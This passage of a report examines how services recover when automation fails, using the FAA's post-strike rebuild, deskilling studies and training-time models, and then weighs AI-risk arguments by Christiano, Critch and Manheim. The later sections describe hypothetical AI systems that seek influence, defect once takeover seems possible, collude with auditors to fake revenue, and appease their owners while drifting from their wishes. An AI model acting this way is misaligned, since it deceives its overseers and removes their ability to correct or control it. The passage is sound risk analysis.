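The FAA therefore needed about 11 years to rebuild its controller workforce almost completely. In 1995 it still had only about 14,400 controllers, about 5% fewer than the strikers and the remaining operational controllers combined.

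### Where the comparison with automation fails

After the strike, thousands of experienced controllers still had their skills and many were willing to return, but the government refused to rehire them. GAO's *FAA Staffing* (1986) reported that, five years after the strike, 60% of working controllers and 85% of facility managers opposed rehiring any of them, partly out of concern for morale. When President Clinton let them apply again in 1993, the FAA received more than 5,000 applications in about six weeks. Part of the 11 years was therefore the result of a political choice. A company whose last manual planners retired long ago would have no trained former staff to rehire.

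In other ways the FAA had an easier task than a company that has lost its software. Its radar, radios and computers still worked, its procedures were written down, and its academy had been running the screening course for more than five years. The company must teach people to work without their usual tools, and may have to invent the procedures first.

The jobs also differ. A controller's mistake can kill hundreds of people, so the FAA required an aptitude test, a strict medical examination and a background check, and recruits for its centres and towers had to be under 31. Much warehouse work is easier to learn, so eleven years is a poor forecast for logistics. The strike is better evidence that a service can recover most of its volume in weeks but still need years to replace its experts.

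### Present training times

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics records what education people usually need to enter an occupation and how much on-the-job training they then need to become competent. It groups train dispatchers with other dispatchers and has no entry for supply planners, whose work falls between that of logisticians and planning clerks. The table combines the Bureau's categories with the FAA's figures for controllers and the European Union's rules for professional lorry drivers.

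| Job | Course or entry requirement | Further time to competence |
|---|---|---|
| Lorry driver | EU: 280 hours, or 140 in an accelerated course; US: a driving course with no federal minimum of hours | US: up to a month |
| Train dispatcher | US: a school diploma and the railway's own training | 1 to 12 months, the range for dispatchers in general |
| Air traffic controller | US: a few months at the FAA's academy | About two to three years at the first facility |
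| Supply planner | US: a bachelor's degree for logisticians, a school diploma for planning clerks | None listed for logisticians; 1 to 12 months for planning clerks |

At 35 hours a week, the two European lorry-driving courses take eight weeks and four weeks. A 2024 US rule introduced certification for train dispatchers but let each railway decide how long their training lasts, so a single national figure would mean little.

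These times are for reaching different standards. Controllers train for two or three years to be formally certified to handle live traffic alone, whereas the driver's month is only the training an employer typically adds after the driver has a licence. The missing figure for logisticians probably doesn't mean they need no training, since a new graduate doesn't know which suppliers deliver late or which shops exaggerate their orders.

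Some of this knowledge is also tied to a place. After the strike, even a fully qualified controller who moved from one airport facility to another had to repeat every relevant stage of training, because the airspace and the way of working were different. A planner who moved from frozen food to fresh milk would probably need some retraining too, though less.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

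Estimates based on training times assume that people keep the skills they learn. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation takes away the practice people need to maintain those skills. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

Her argument starts with designers who regard the human operator as unreliable and automate as much of the job as they can. They leave the operator with the tasks they don't know how to automate, including taking over when the automation fails, which may be the hardest of all.

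An experienced operator changes the output of a chemical process with a few well-timed adjustments, and the process settles smoothly at the new level. A beginner overshoots, corrects too much and overshoots again. This timing fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become a beginner, even though an emergency requires more skill than an ordinary day. If so, he can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from his own clumsy correction.

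Knowledge of how the plant works also fades without use. People recall best what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing the result, so classroom teaching is a weak substitute. Operators also need to know the plant's current condition. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn it. An operator called from monitoring to an emergency has to act without that knowledge.

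Watching the automation does not keep people ready either. Bainbridge cited research in which even highly motivated people could not stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Asking them to write down the readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. The automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it, so the operator learns of it only when it is beyond control.

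She also saw a problem that would take a generation to appear. The operators who monitored the automated plants of her day had once run such plants by hand, and the plants depended on the skills they had learned that way. Their successors would never have learned them. Asahi's employees in their fifties closely fit her description of the operators with manual experience.

Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" recommends that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impossible. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so the paper also recommends teaching general strategies for solving problems. The plants that fail least often may need to spend the most on training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

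Bainbridge bases her argument on other people's experiments and doesn't measure how fast skills fade. Her argument also fits some jobs better than others. Ordering shampoo needs no delicate timing, so the manual skill should survive a long break, but the judgement behind the order is more like the process knowledge she described.

### What pilots forget

Airline pilots are a good test of whether manual skills survive automation, because autopilots fly most of each journey and simulators can measure how pilots perform without them. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and gradually removed the automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control skills were rusty but mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practised.

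Their reasoning had suffered more. Without a moving map, many had trouble tracking the aircraft's position, deciding what to do next or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots who let their minds wander while the automation flew tended to do worse at these tasks, so staying mentally involved may protect these skills. The study tested only 16 pilots and had no earlier measurements of them, so it can't show how much skill any of them had lost.

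Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, tested 126 airline pilots on a landing approach without automatic guidance. Recent practice was a better predictor of their precision than long experience. Long-haul pilots, who land far less often than short-haul pilots, flew less precisely. This qualifies the more reassuring result on manual skill, though the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

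For logistics, the loss of reasoning is the more relevant finding. A planner who has let software place orders for ten years could still fill in an order form, but she may no longer know how much extra milk a shop needs before a bank holiday, or notice that a stock figure is impossible.

### The colonoscopy study and its critics

The most direct evidence of skill loss from an AI tool comes from a study of Polish doctors who perform colonoscopies. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspicious spots on the screen, and the doctor decides what to do about them.

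*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 and switched it on or off depending on the date. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

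| Colonoscopies without AI | Before the tool arrived | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 795 | 648 |
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |

The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The later patients were slightly younger and more often men. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. But the fall in the number of adenomas per colonoscopy was not statistically significant, and the doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before.

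The study's main weakness is that other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told Science Media Centre Spain that the number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier or more tired doctors might have missed more adenomas with or without the tool. The study had no comparison group of equally busy doctors who never used AI, so it can't rule this out.

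van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title, accept the result but object to treating it as a reason to retreat from AI. They argue that people practise a task less when a tool does it reliably, and turn their attention to other parts of the job. A hospital can accept this if it keeps the skills it needs for days when the tool is missing or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors described the study as designed to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

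A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), has since found no lasting loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured the share in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Yuichi Mori also worked on the earlier study.

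| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group had changed significantly by the end. Six doctors found polyps less often than at the start, five more often, and two about as often. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher odds, so it excludes a loss as large as the Polish estimate but not a smaller one. The trial left out small polyps, and some of the less experienced doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last phase.

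Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had given it up entirely. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the lost skill may return once the tool is gone. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such effects are. If they do fade, people who once had a skill could recover it on the job far sooner than a newcomer could learn it. That would help a company only if it still employs its former planners.

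### What an organisation forgets

Some knowledge lies in how a group arranges its people, tools and routines. One worker knows which part to fit first, another has the tool ready, and a supervisor knows whom to call when a part is missing. If the group breaks up, the work can slow down even if each person remembers everything.

Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, measured this kind of loss in the production of Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner. Aircraft makers usually need fewer hours of labour for each new plane as they gain experience. Lockheed did at first, but after it cut production in the mid-1970s, it needed more hours per plane again. Benkard estimated that the company lost about 4% of its accumulated production experience each month, so only 61% of it would remain after a year without new production:

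0.96¹² ≈ 0.61

A common rule of thumb for aircraft is that doubling a company's experience cuts the labour per plane by a fifth. Under that rule, a company left with 61% of its experience would need only about 17% more labour for the next plane.

Layoffs and job changes at Lockheed caused part of this loss, so not all of it was organisational in the strict sense. The workers who were laid off took their skills with them. Seniority rules moved many of the others into unfamiliar jobs, where Lockheed could no longer use what they knew, even though they had forgotten nothing. The estimate combines both effects.

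A distributor that returned to manual work after many years would have a similar problem even if it could rehire every former planner. The planners might remember how to write an order, but the paper forms, the twice-daily call to the warehouse and the supplier's clerk who answered the phone would be gone.

### An estimate of the time to rebuild

A simple calculation shows how training time and the number of teachers together limit a recovery. Suppose a service needs 10,000 skilled people and has 1,000. Half of them teach, each teacher takes two trainees, and 70% of the trainees pass. All the numbers are invented, apart from the pass rate, which is the FAA academy's before the strike. The staff then grow with each course by this factor:

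growth = 1 + share who teach × trainees per teacher × pass rate = 1 + 0.5 × 2 × 0.7 = 1.7

| Course | Staff at the start | Trainees | New qualified staff | Staff at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 700 | 1,700 |
| 2 | 1,700 | 1,700 | 1,190 | 2,890 |
| 3 | 2,890 | 2,890 | 2,023 | 4,913 |
| 4 | 4,913 | 4,913 | 3,439 | 8,352 |
| 5 | 8,352 | 8,352 | 5,846 | 14,198 |

The service passes 10,000 during the fifth course, even if that course is much smaller than the table shows. Rebuilding therefore takes five years if each course lasts a year, or 15 months if each lasts three months. Course length matters so much because each group of graduates supplies the teachers for the next.

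The calculation assumes that people can teach as soon as they pass. If they must first gain experience for the length of another course, the service needs six courses instead of five. If the pass rate drops to 43%, as at the high-altitude centres, the growth factor falls to 1.43 and the service needs seven courses.

The FAA's numbers allow a rough check. It had 4,669 controllers left after losing 10,438, so it needed to grow a little more than threefold. If the workforce grows by a factor of 1.43 with each three-year course, this takes four courses, or 12 years, which is close to the actual 11. The agreement is partly luck, because the FAA took in trainees continuously, hired some military controllers who already knew the work, and had academy staff to teach the first stage.

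### When the teachers also have to run the service

Half of the 1,000 skilled people can teach only if the other 500 can keep the service running. This is unlikely after a serious failure, because the skilled people are busy keeping food or trains moving.

| Share of staff who teach | Growth per course | Courses needed | Three-month courses | One-year courses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.70 | 5 | 15 months | 5 years |
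| A quarter | 1.35 | 8 | 2 years | 8 years |
| A tenth | 1.14 | 18 | 4½ years | 18 years |
| None | 1.00 | Never reached | Never | Never |

The table assumes that the same share of the staff teaches throughout, and varying that share can avoid the longest times. Suppose the service always needs 900 people at work and every other qualified person may teach, up to half the staff. Only 100 can teach in the first course, but graduates soon join them, and the service still reaches a staff of 10,000 after six courses.

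The early graduates therefore make the largest difference. Managers under pressure will want to put them straight to work instead of having them teach, which eases the immediate shortage but delays every later course. Temporarily reducing service, as the FAA did with airline flights, frees some experts to teach.

Reorganisation takes time in addition to the time people spend learning. A company has to find recruits, write procedures, print forms, and decide who may approve what. In 1988 the FAA needed an average of 18 months to hire a new controller, largely because of background and medical checks. It later redesigned the process and cut this to about six weeks, but by then most of the rebuilding was over.

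Suppose a company needs six months to prepare its first course and another month between courses to place graduates and enrol new trainees. Over five courses, these delays add ten months to the recovery. It then takes 70 months instead of 60 if each course lasts a year, an increase of a sixth, and 25 months instead of 15 if each lasts three months, an increase of two-thirds. For jobs that people learn quickly, a company could therefore save more time by preparing the forms, procedures and lists of former employees in advance than by shortening the training.

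## The argument that a failure of automation could become unrecoverable

Southwest, NATS, Amazon, Maersk, Hydro and Asahi all recovered from their failures. Some AI researchers argue that a future failure could be unrecoverable, because society may come to depend on AI systems so heavily that people can neither manage without them nor repair them in time. The best-known versions come from Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch. Both describe hypothetical futures with AI systems far more capable and widespread than today's AI agents, so most of the real evidence for testing their arguments comes from conventional automation.

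### Christiano's correlated automation failure

Christiano works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems try to do what people want. In 2019 he described a "correlated automation failure", in which many systems fail together for connected reasons. His argument has five steps:

1. Society comes to depend on AI systems to run companies, law enforcement, armies and other essential services.
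2. Some systems fail badly along the way. An automated company might run off with the money, for example. People correct these failures while they are small, so they may never see a medium-sized one that would frighten them into depending less on AI.
3. Dependence eventually reaches a point where society could not recover if many systems failed together.
4. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack creates conditions unlike those in the systems' training. A few systems malfunction, which makes conditions stranger for the others, and the failures spread. Frightened people make mistakes too.
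5. People cannot take the work back, and the loss of control is permanent.

Christiano's version also involves AI systems that seek influence. Training favours systems that perform well, and a system that wants influence has a reason to perform well because people then give it more to do. Once such systems expect to gain more from a catastrophe than from cooperating, they stop cooperating. For Christiano, the main difference from a normal accident is that the systems are still there afterwards and are too sophisticated to remove. He did not think this was the most likely future, and expected people to solve alignment well enough to avoid a catastrophe.

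One reader objected that the most influential systems would police each other because they would have the most to lose from a catastrophe. The reader compared such a catastrophe to all the world's leaders launching coups on the same day, which is possible but unlikely. Another reader answered that such failures need little coordination, and pointed to China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power for themselves.

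Christiano gave a fuller answer in a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023). He argued that a single AI system that misbehaves will fail because people and other AI systems will stop it. All the systems may therefore behave well while a takeover is impossible, so their good behaviour is little evidence of what they would do if one became possible. If a war weakened human control, a few might defect, which would improve the chances for the rest, as in a human revolt. He called his conclusions speculative, put their probability in the tens of per cent, and expected experiments to provide clear evidence in advance if the problem was real.

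### The part that needs no motive

The first four steps could happen without any system seeking influence. Forecasting software faltered during the COVID-19 pandemic because its training data included nothing similar. The last step is harder to explain without such a motive, because people can still switch off a broken ordering program or reinstall last month's version. The failure would then become permanent only if people ran out of food, fuel, skills or time before they could rebuild.

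Christiano does not say when a failure in his scenario would become unrecoverable. One reader who later returned to the scenario became less confident in it because it doesn't distinguish recoverable shocks from unrecoverable ones. The scenario also leaves open whether AI would have to control armies or basic infrastructure.

Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, makes an argument that needs no motive at all. He proposes that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, society will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. His simplest model is a system that needs every one of its parts:

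chance of failure = 1 − (1 − *F*₁) × (1 − *F*₂) × … × (1 − *F*ₙ)

Here *F*₁ is the chance that the first part fails, *F*₂ the chance that the second does, and so on. If each part has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, a system with 10 parts has a 10% chance of failing and one with 100 parts has a 63% chance.

A farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and draft animals, and could often borrow from neighbours when something went wrong. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialised chips and remote servers. Manheim describes a dairy farm that used to order its supplies on paper. If the farm lost its online software today, it might not know what it had in stock or how much it usually bought, and could be unable to feed its cows.

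Manheim makes three assumptions and accepts that his hypothesis fails if any of them is false:

- New technology continues to favour efficiency over resilience in at least one critical system, such as farming or transport.
- Economic growth does not make resources so abundant that backups become easy to afford.
- Weaknesses remain hard to find in advance.

The faults at NATS and Amazon fit the third assumption, since nobody found either one before it caused an outage. The first assumption is more doubtful, because engineers deliberately made computer networks resilient, so technology does not have to become more fragile. Manheim replies that engineers prepare only for the faults they expect.

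Manheim's formula exaggerates the danger when parts have substitutes. The dairy farmer, for example, could telephone the feed supplier. The formula also gives only the chance that a system stops, not the chance that nobody can restart it. Manheim thinks the risk is probably not yet critical.

Dependence on automation is not new either. During Christiano's talk in February 2023, a listener pointed out that it would also be dangerous if every PID controller, the simple kind that keeps temperatures, pressures and speeds steady in industrial plants, failed at once. Christiano agreed that the sudden loss of a common technology could be deadly. But he thought that if all deep-learning systems, the kind behind today's AI models, had turned against people that day, "we'd probably be OK". Companies have given AI more work since then.

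PID controllers are widely used, but there is no obvious reason why they would all fail on the same day. AI agents could fail together if most of them ran on a few models or relied on a few suppliers. An argument that doesn't attribute motives to AI agents therefore depends heavily on common-cause failure.

### Critch's production web

Critch's 2021 "production web" scenario requires no sudden shock. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of society-wide risks from AI, retells it. Software that assists managers becomes good enough to replace them, and later versions replace engineers and almost everyone else. Products become cheaper, and the average quality of life rises in almost every country. Companies that insist on keeping people in charge can't match their competitors' prices, so they automate or close.

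The automated companies prefer to trade with each other because they can negotiate faster that way. Eventually a group of companies in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing can supply all its own needs. Their goals are a vague mixture of profit, size, market share and status, which the software learned by imitating human business leaders. Auditors find no records they can follow, and even the boards can't tell whether their companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity".

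These companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies for basic needs. At best, a shutdown would bring "decades of economic dislocation, deprivation, and possibly famine". At worst, the result is war with the companies or human extinction.

No single party is responsible for this outcome, because each company is only responding to competition. Critch argues that it hardly matters which jobs companies automate first, since the pressure to produce more leads to the same result. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a version in which governments compete too. Some require human oversight of major business decisions, but others use tax incentives to attract the automated companies, which bring in revenue without needing schools or hospitals. This is a plausible way for one country's safety rules to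 fail, though a fictional scenario is not evidence of how likely it is.

### Would companies aligned with their owners do this?

In the comments on Critch's post, Christiano objected that companies whose AI systems were aligned with their owners would not behave this way, because the owners need food and air. If these ran short, an AI manager working for the owners would try to secure them, and would have warned the board much earlier.

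Christiano also doubted that caring for people would put a company at much of a disadvantage. He estimated that if an investor saved 95% of her income while everyone else saved 99%, her share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to savings, the loss is closer to a third, which strengthens his point.

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. An automated chief executive might at first discuss its decisions regularly with the board. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to hold fewer, even though every board would prefer all companies to keep them. The AI follows its instructions each time, but the company gradually moves away from what its owners want. Critch saw this mainly as companies failing to reach an agreement with each other.

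Christiano answered that a central example of misalignment is an AI that keeps its owners satisfied while drifting from what they really want. Another participant argued that the United States, China and a few other powers could force a slowdown if their own AI advisers warned them that the race would kill everyone. Critch was less confident, and put the chance that such a race would end in human extinction this century at 10% or more.

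Christiano has the better argument about the ending of Critch's story, because the story doesn't fully explain why AI systems that work for people would let those people starve. But his objection does not rule out growing dependence. Companies that served their owners faithfully would still automate freight, drop their paper procedures and prefer fast trading partners, because doing so saves money. They would be just as hard to replace if a shared fault stopped them. Critch's story therefore supports Christiano's first step, even for readers who reject its ending.

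### Whether dependence grows unnoticed

Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes how successful repairs could hide growing dependence on AI. In the story, AI runs factories, warehouses and shipping. One factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist, and an AI adviser invests its client's money in a fraud. People respond by adding more checks, which work. But AI systems also run the checks, and eventually nobody can tell without asking another AI whether a factory makes household goods or weapons. For a while people could still shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would lose its military position. Christiano says this outcome is worse than he expects.

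In his 2023 talk he added that people might train AI systems only on failures they had corrected. The systems could then learn to avoid small misbehaviour that people can correct, but not misbehaviour too large for anyone to reverse. This applies only to systems with a reason to misbehave. Repairs to ordinary software can hide a company's dependence on it in a simpler way, if the company sees fewer outages each year and never measures how it would manage without the software.

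Small failures can also make a system safer by prompting repairs that limit the damage from the next failure, such as Amazon's planned cap on its load balancers. These repairs reduce dependence on the software, but dependence grows if a repair only makes the software more reliable.

Greater reliability also gives people less practice, as Bainbridge argued. If a system fails at random once every 20 years on average, about 61% of people who spend ten years in the job will never work through a failure. Drills can replace some of that experience, and some manual skills survive long gaps.

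Companies have reason to keep reserves, since a long outage can cost them hundreds of millions of dollars. But a company often pays only part of what its failures cost. NATS, for example, expected a penalty of about 2% of the total cost of its failure. A company in that position has little financial reason to prepare as thoroughly as its customers would like.

*Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, covered 24 companies in trade, transport and utilities. It found none that addressed multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact, although experts rated the sector's vulnerability to them as high. The sample is small, so the true share addressing these risks among the thousand largest companies could be as high as 18%. Many of these companies probably have plans for ordinary outages that would also help if AI agents failed.

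### Whether people could still repair the damage

Past recoveries are the best evidence against Christiano's last step. Critch and Russell discuss the 2010 "flash crash", when trading programs from many companies wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes. People intervened and reversed the damage, though Critch and Russell warn that this may not always be possible. Share prices are also unusually easy to restore because they can return to their old level the same afternoon, while a logistics failure can cause permanent losses such as spoiled food.

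Most recoveries also relied on other parts of the economy that were still working. Maersk's staff bought USB sticks in local shops and coordinated their work with other companies' software. If the shops, telephones and fuel deliveries had failed too, the staff would have needed much longer. These cases show that people can repair one company in a working economy, but they are much weaker evidence that people could repair many companies at once.

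AI may speed up repairs. It can already help engineers look for faults, and it could rewrite broken software or teach manual procedures to new staff. Christiano's optimistic scenarios include AI systems that keep other AI systems in check. But AI can help with repairs only if it keeps working when the other systems fail, so it should not depend on the same model or supplier as they do.

Different safeguards can also share weaknesses, as AI checkers do. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examined seven AI safety techniques against seven conditions in which they might fail. They tentatively concluded that many of these conditions affect several techniques, though they also found notable differences between techniques. Because the study is theoretical, it does not show how often real safeguards would fail together.

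### What would have to be true

If no AI system resists removal, whether people can recover depends on how long the rebuilding takes, how much food and fuel they have in stock, and how much they can supply by hand. Suppose a country needs at least 60% of its normal supply of some essential product. People working by hand can provide less than that at first, but their capacity rises steadily. The stock needed to cover the gap, in days of normal use, is:

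stock needed = ½ × (minimum need − manual capacity at the start) × days until manual capacity meets the need

The percentages and times in this table are invented.

| Time until manual capacity reaches 60% | Stock needed if it starts at 10% | Stock needed if it starts at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 23 days | 9 days |
| 1 year | 91 days | 37 days |
| 5 years | 456 days | 183 days |

For comparison, the International Energy Agency requires member countries that are net oil importers to hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports, which is roughly 90 days of normal use for a country that imports all its oil. In this example, that stock would almost cover a one-year rebuild that started from 10%, but would fall far short of covering a five-year one. If engineers restored the software sooner, the country would need a smaller stock.

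Stocks help only if people can move them, and some of the oil may be crude, which a refinery has to process first. If the failure has stopped deliveries, a farmer can use only the fuel already on or near the farm, even if the storage tanks at the port are full. Fresh food is a harder problem because it does not keep for a year.

Even if stocks ran out and many people died, the survivors could still recover as long as manual capacity kept rising. The failure would become unrecoverable only if shortages destroyed that capacity faster than people could rebuild it, for example because drivers left work to look for food and training stopped.

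Suppose manual capacity starts at 10%, training adds 5% of the current level each month, and shortages remove 2%. Capacity then grows by 3% a month and reaches 60% after about five years. If shortages remove 8% instead, capacity shrinks by 3% a month and is just under 7% after a year. The airlines' backlogs had a similar tipping point, but an airline can get below it by cancelling flights, while people rebuilding manual capacity still need to eat.

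The failure would also have to affect most countries at once. Otherwise the affected countries could import food, fuel and trained people, much as Maersk flew staff to Malaysia. It would have to last for months and disable older versions of the software as well. None of the failures in conventional automation came close to meeting these conditions, and nobody has shown that AI agents run enough of logistics today for their failure to meet them.

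Manual capacity is probably the easiest of these conditions for a company to change in advance. In the example, raising it from 10% to 40% reduces the stock needed by 60%, however long the rebuilding takes.
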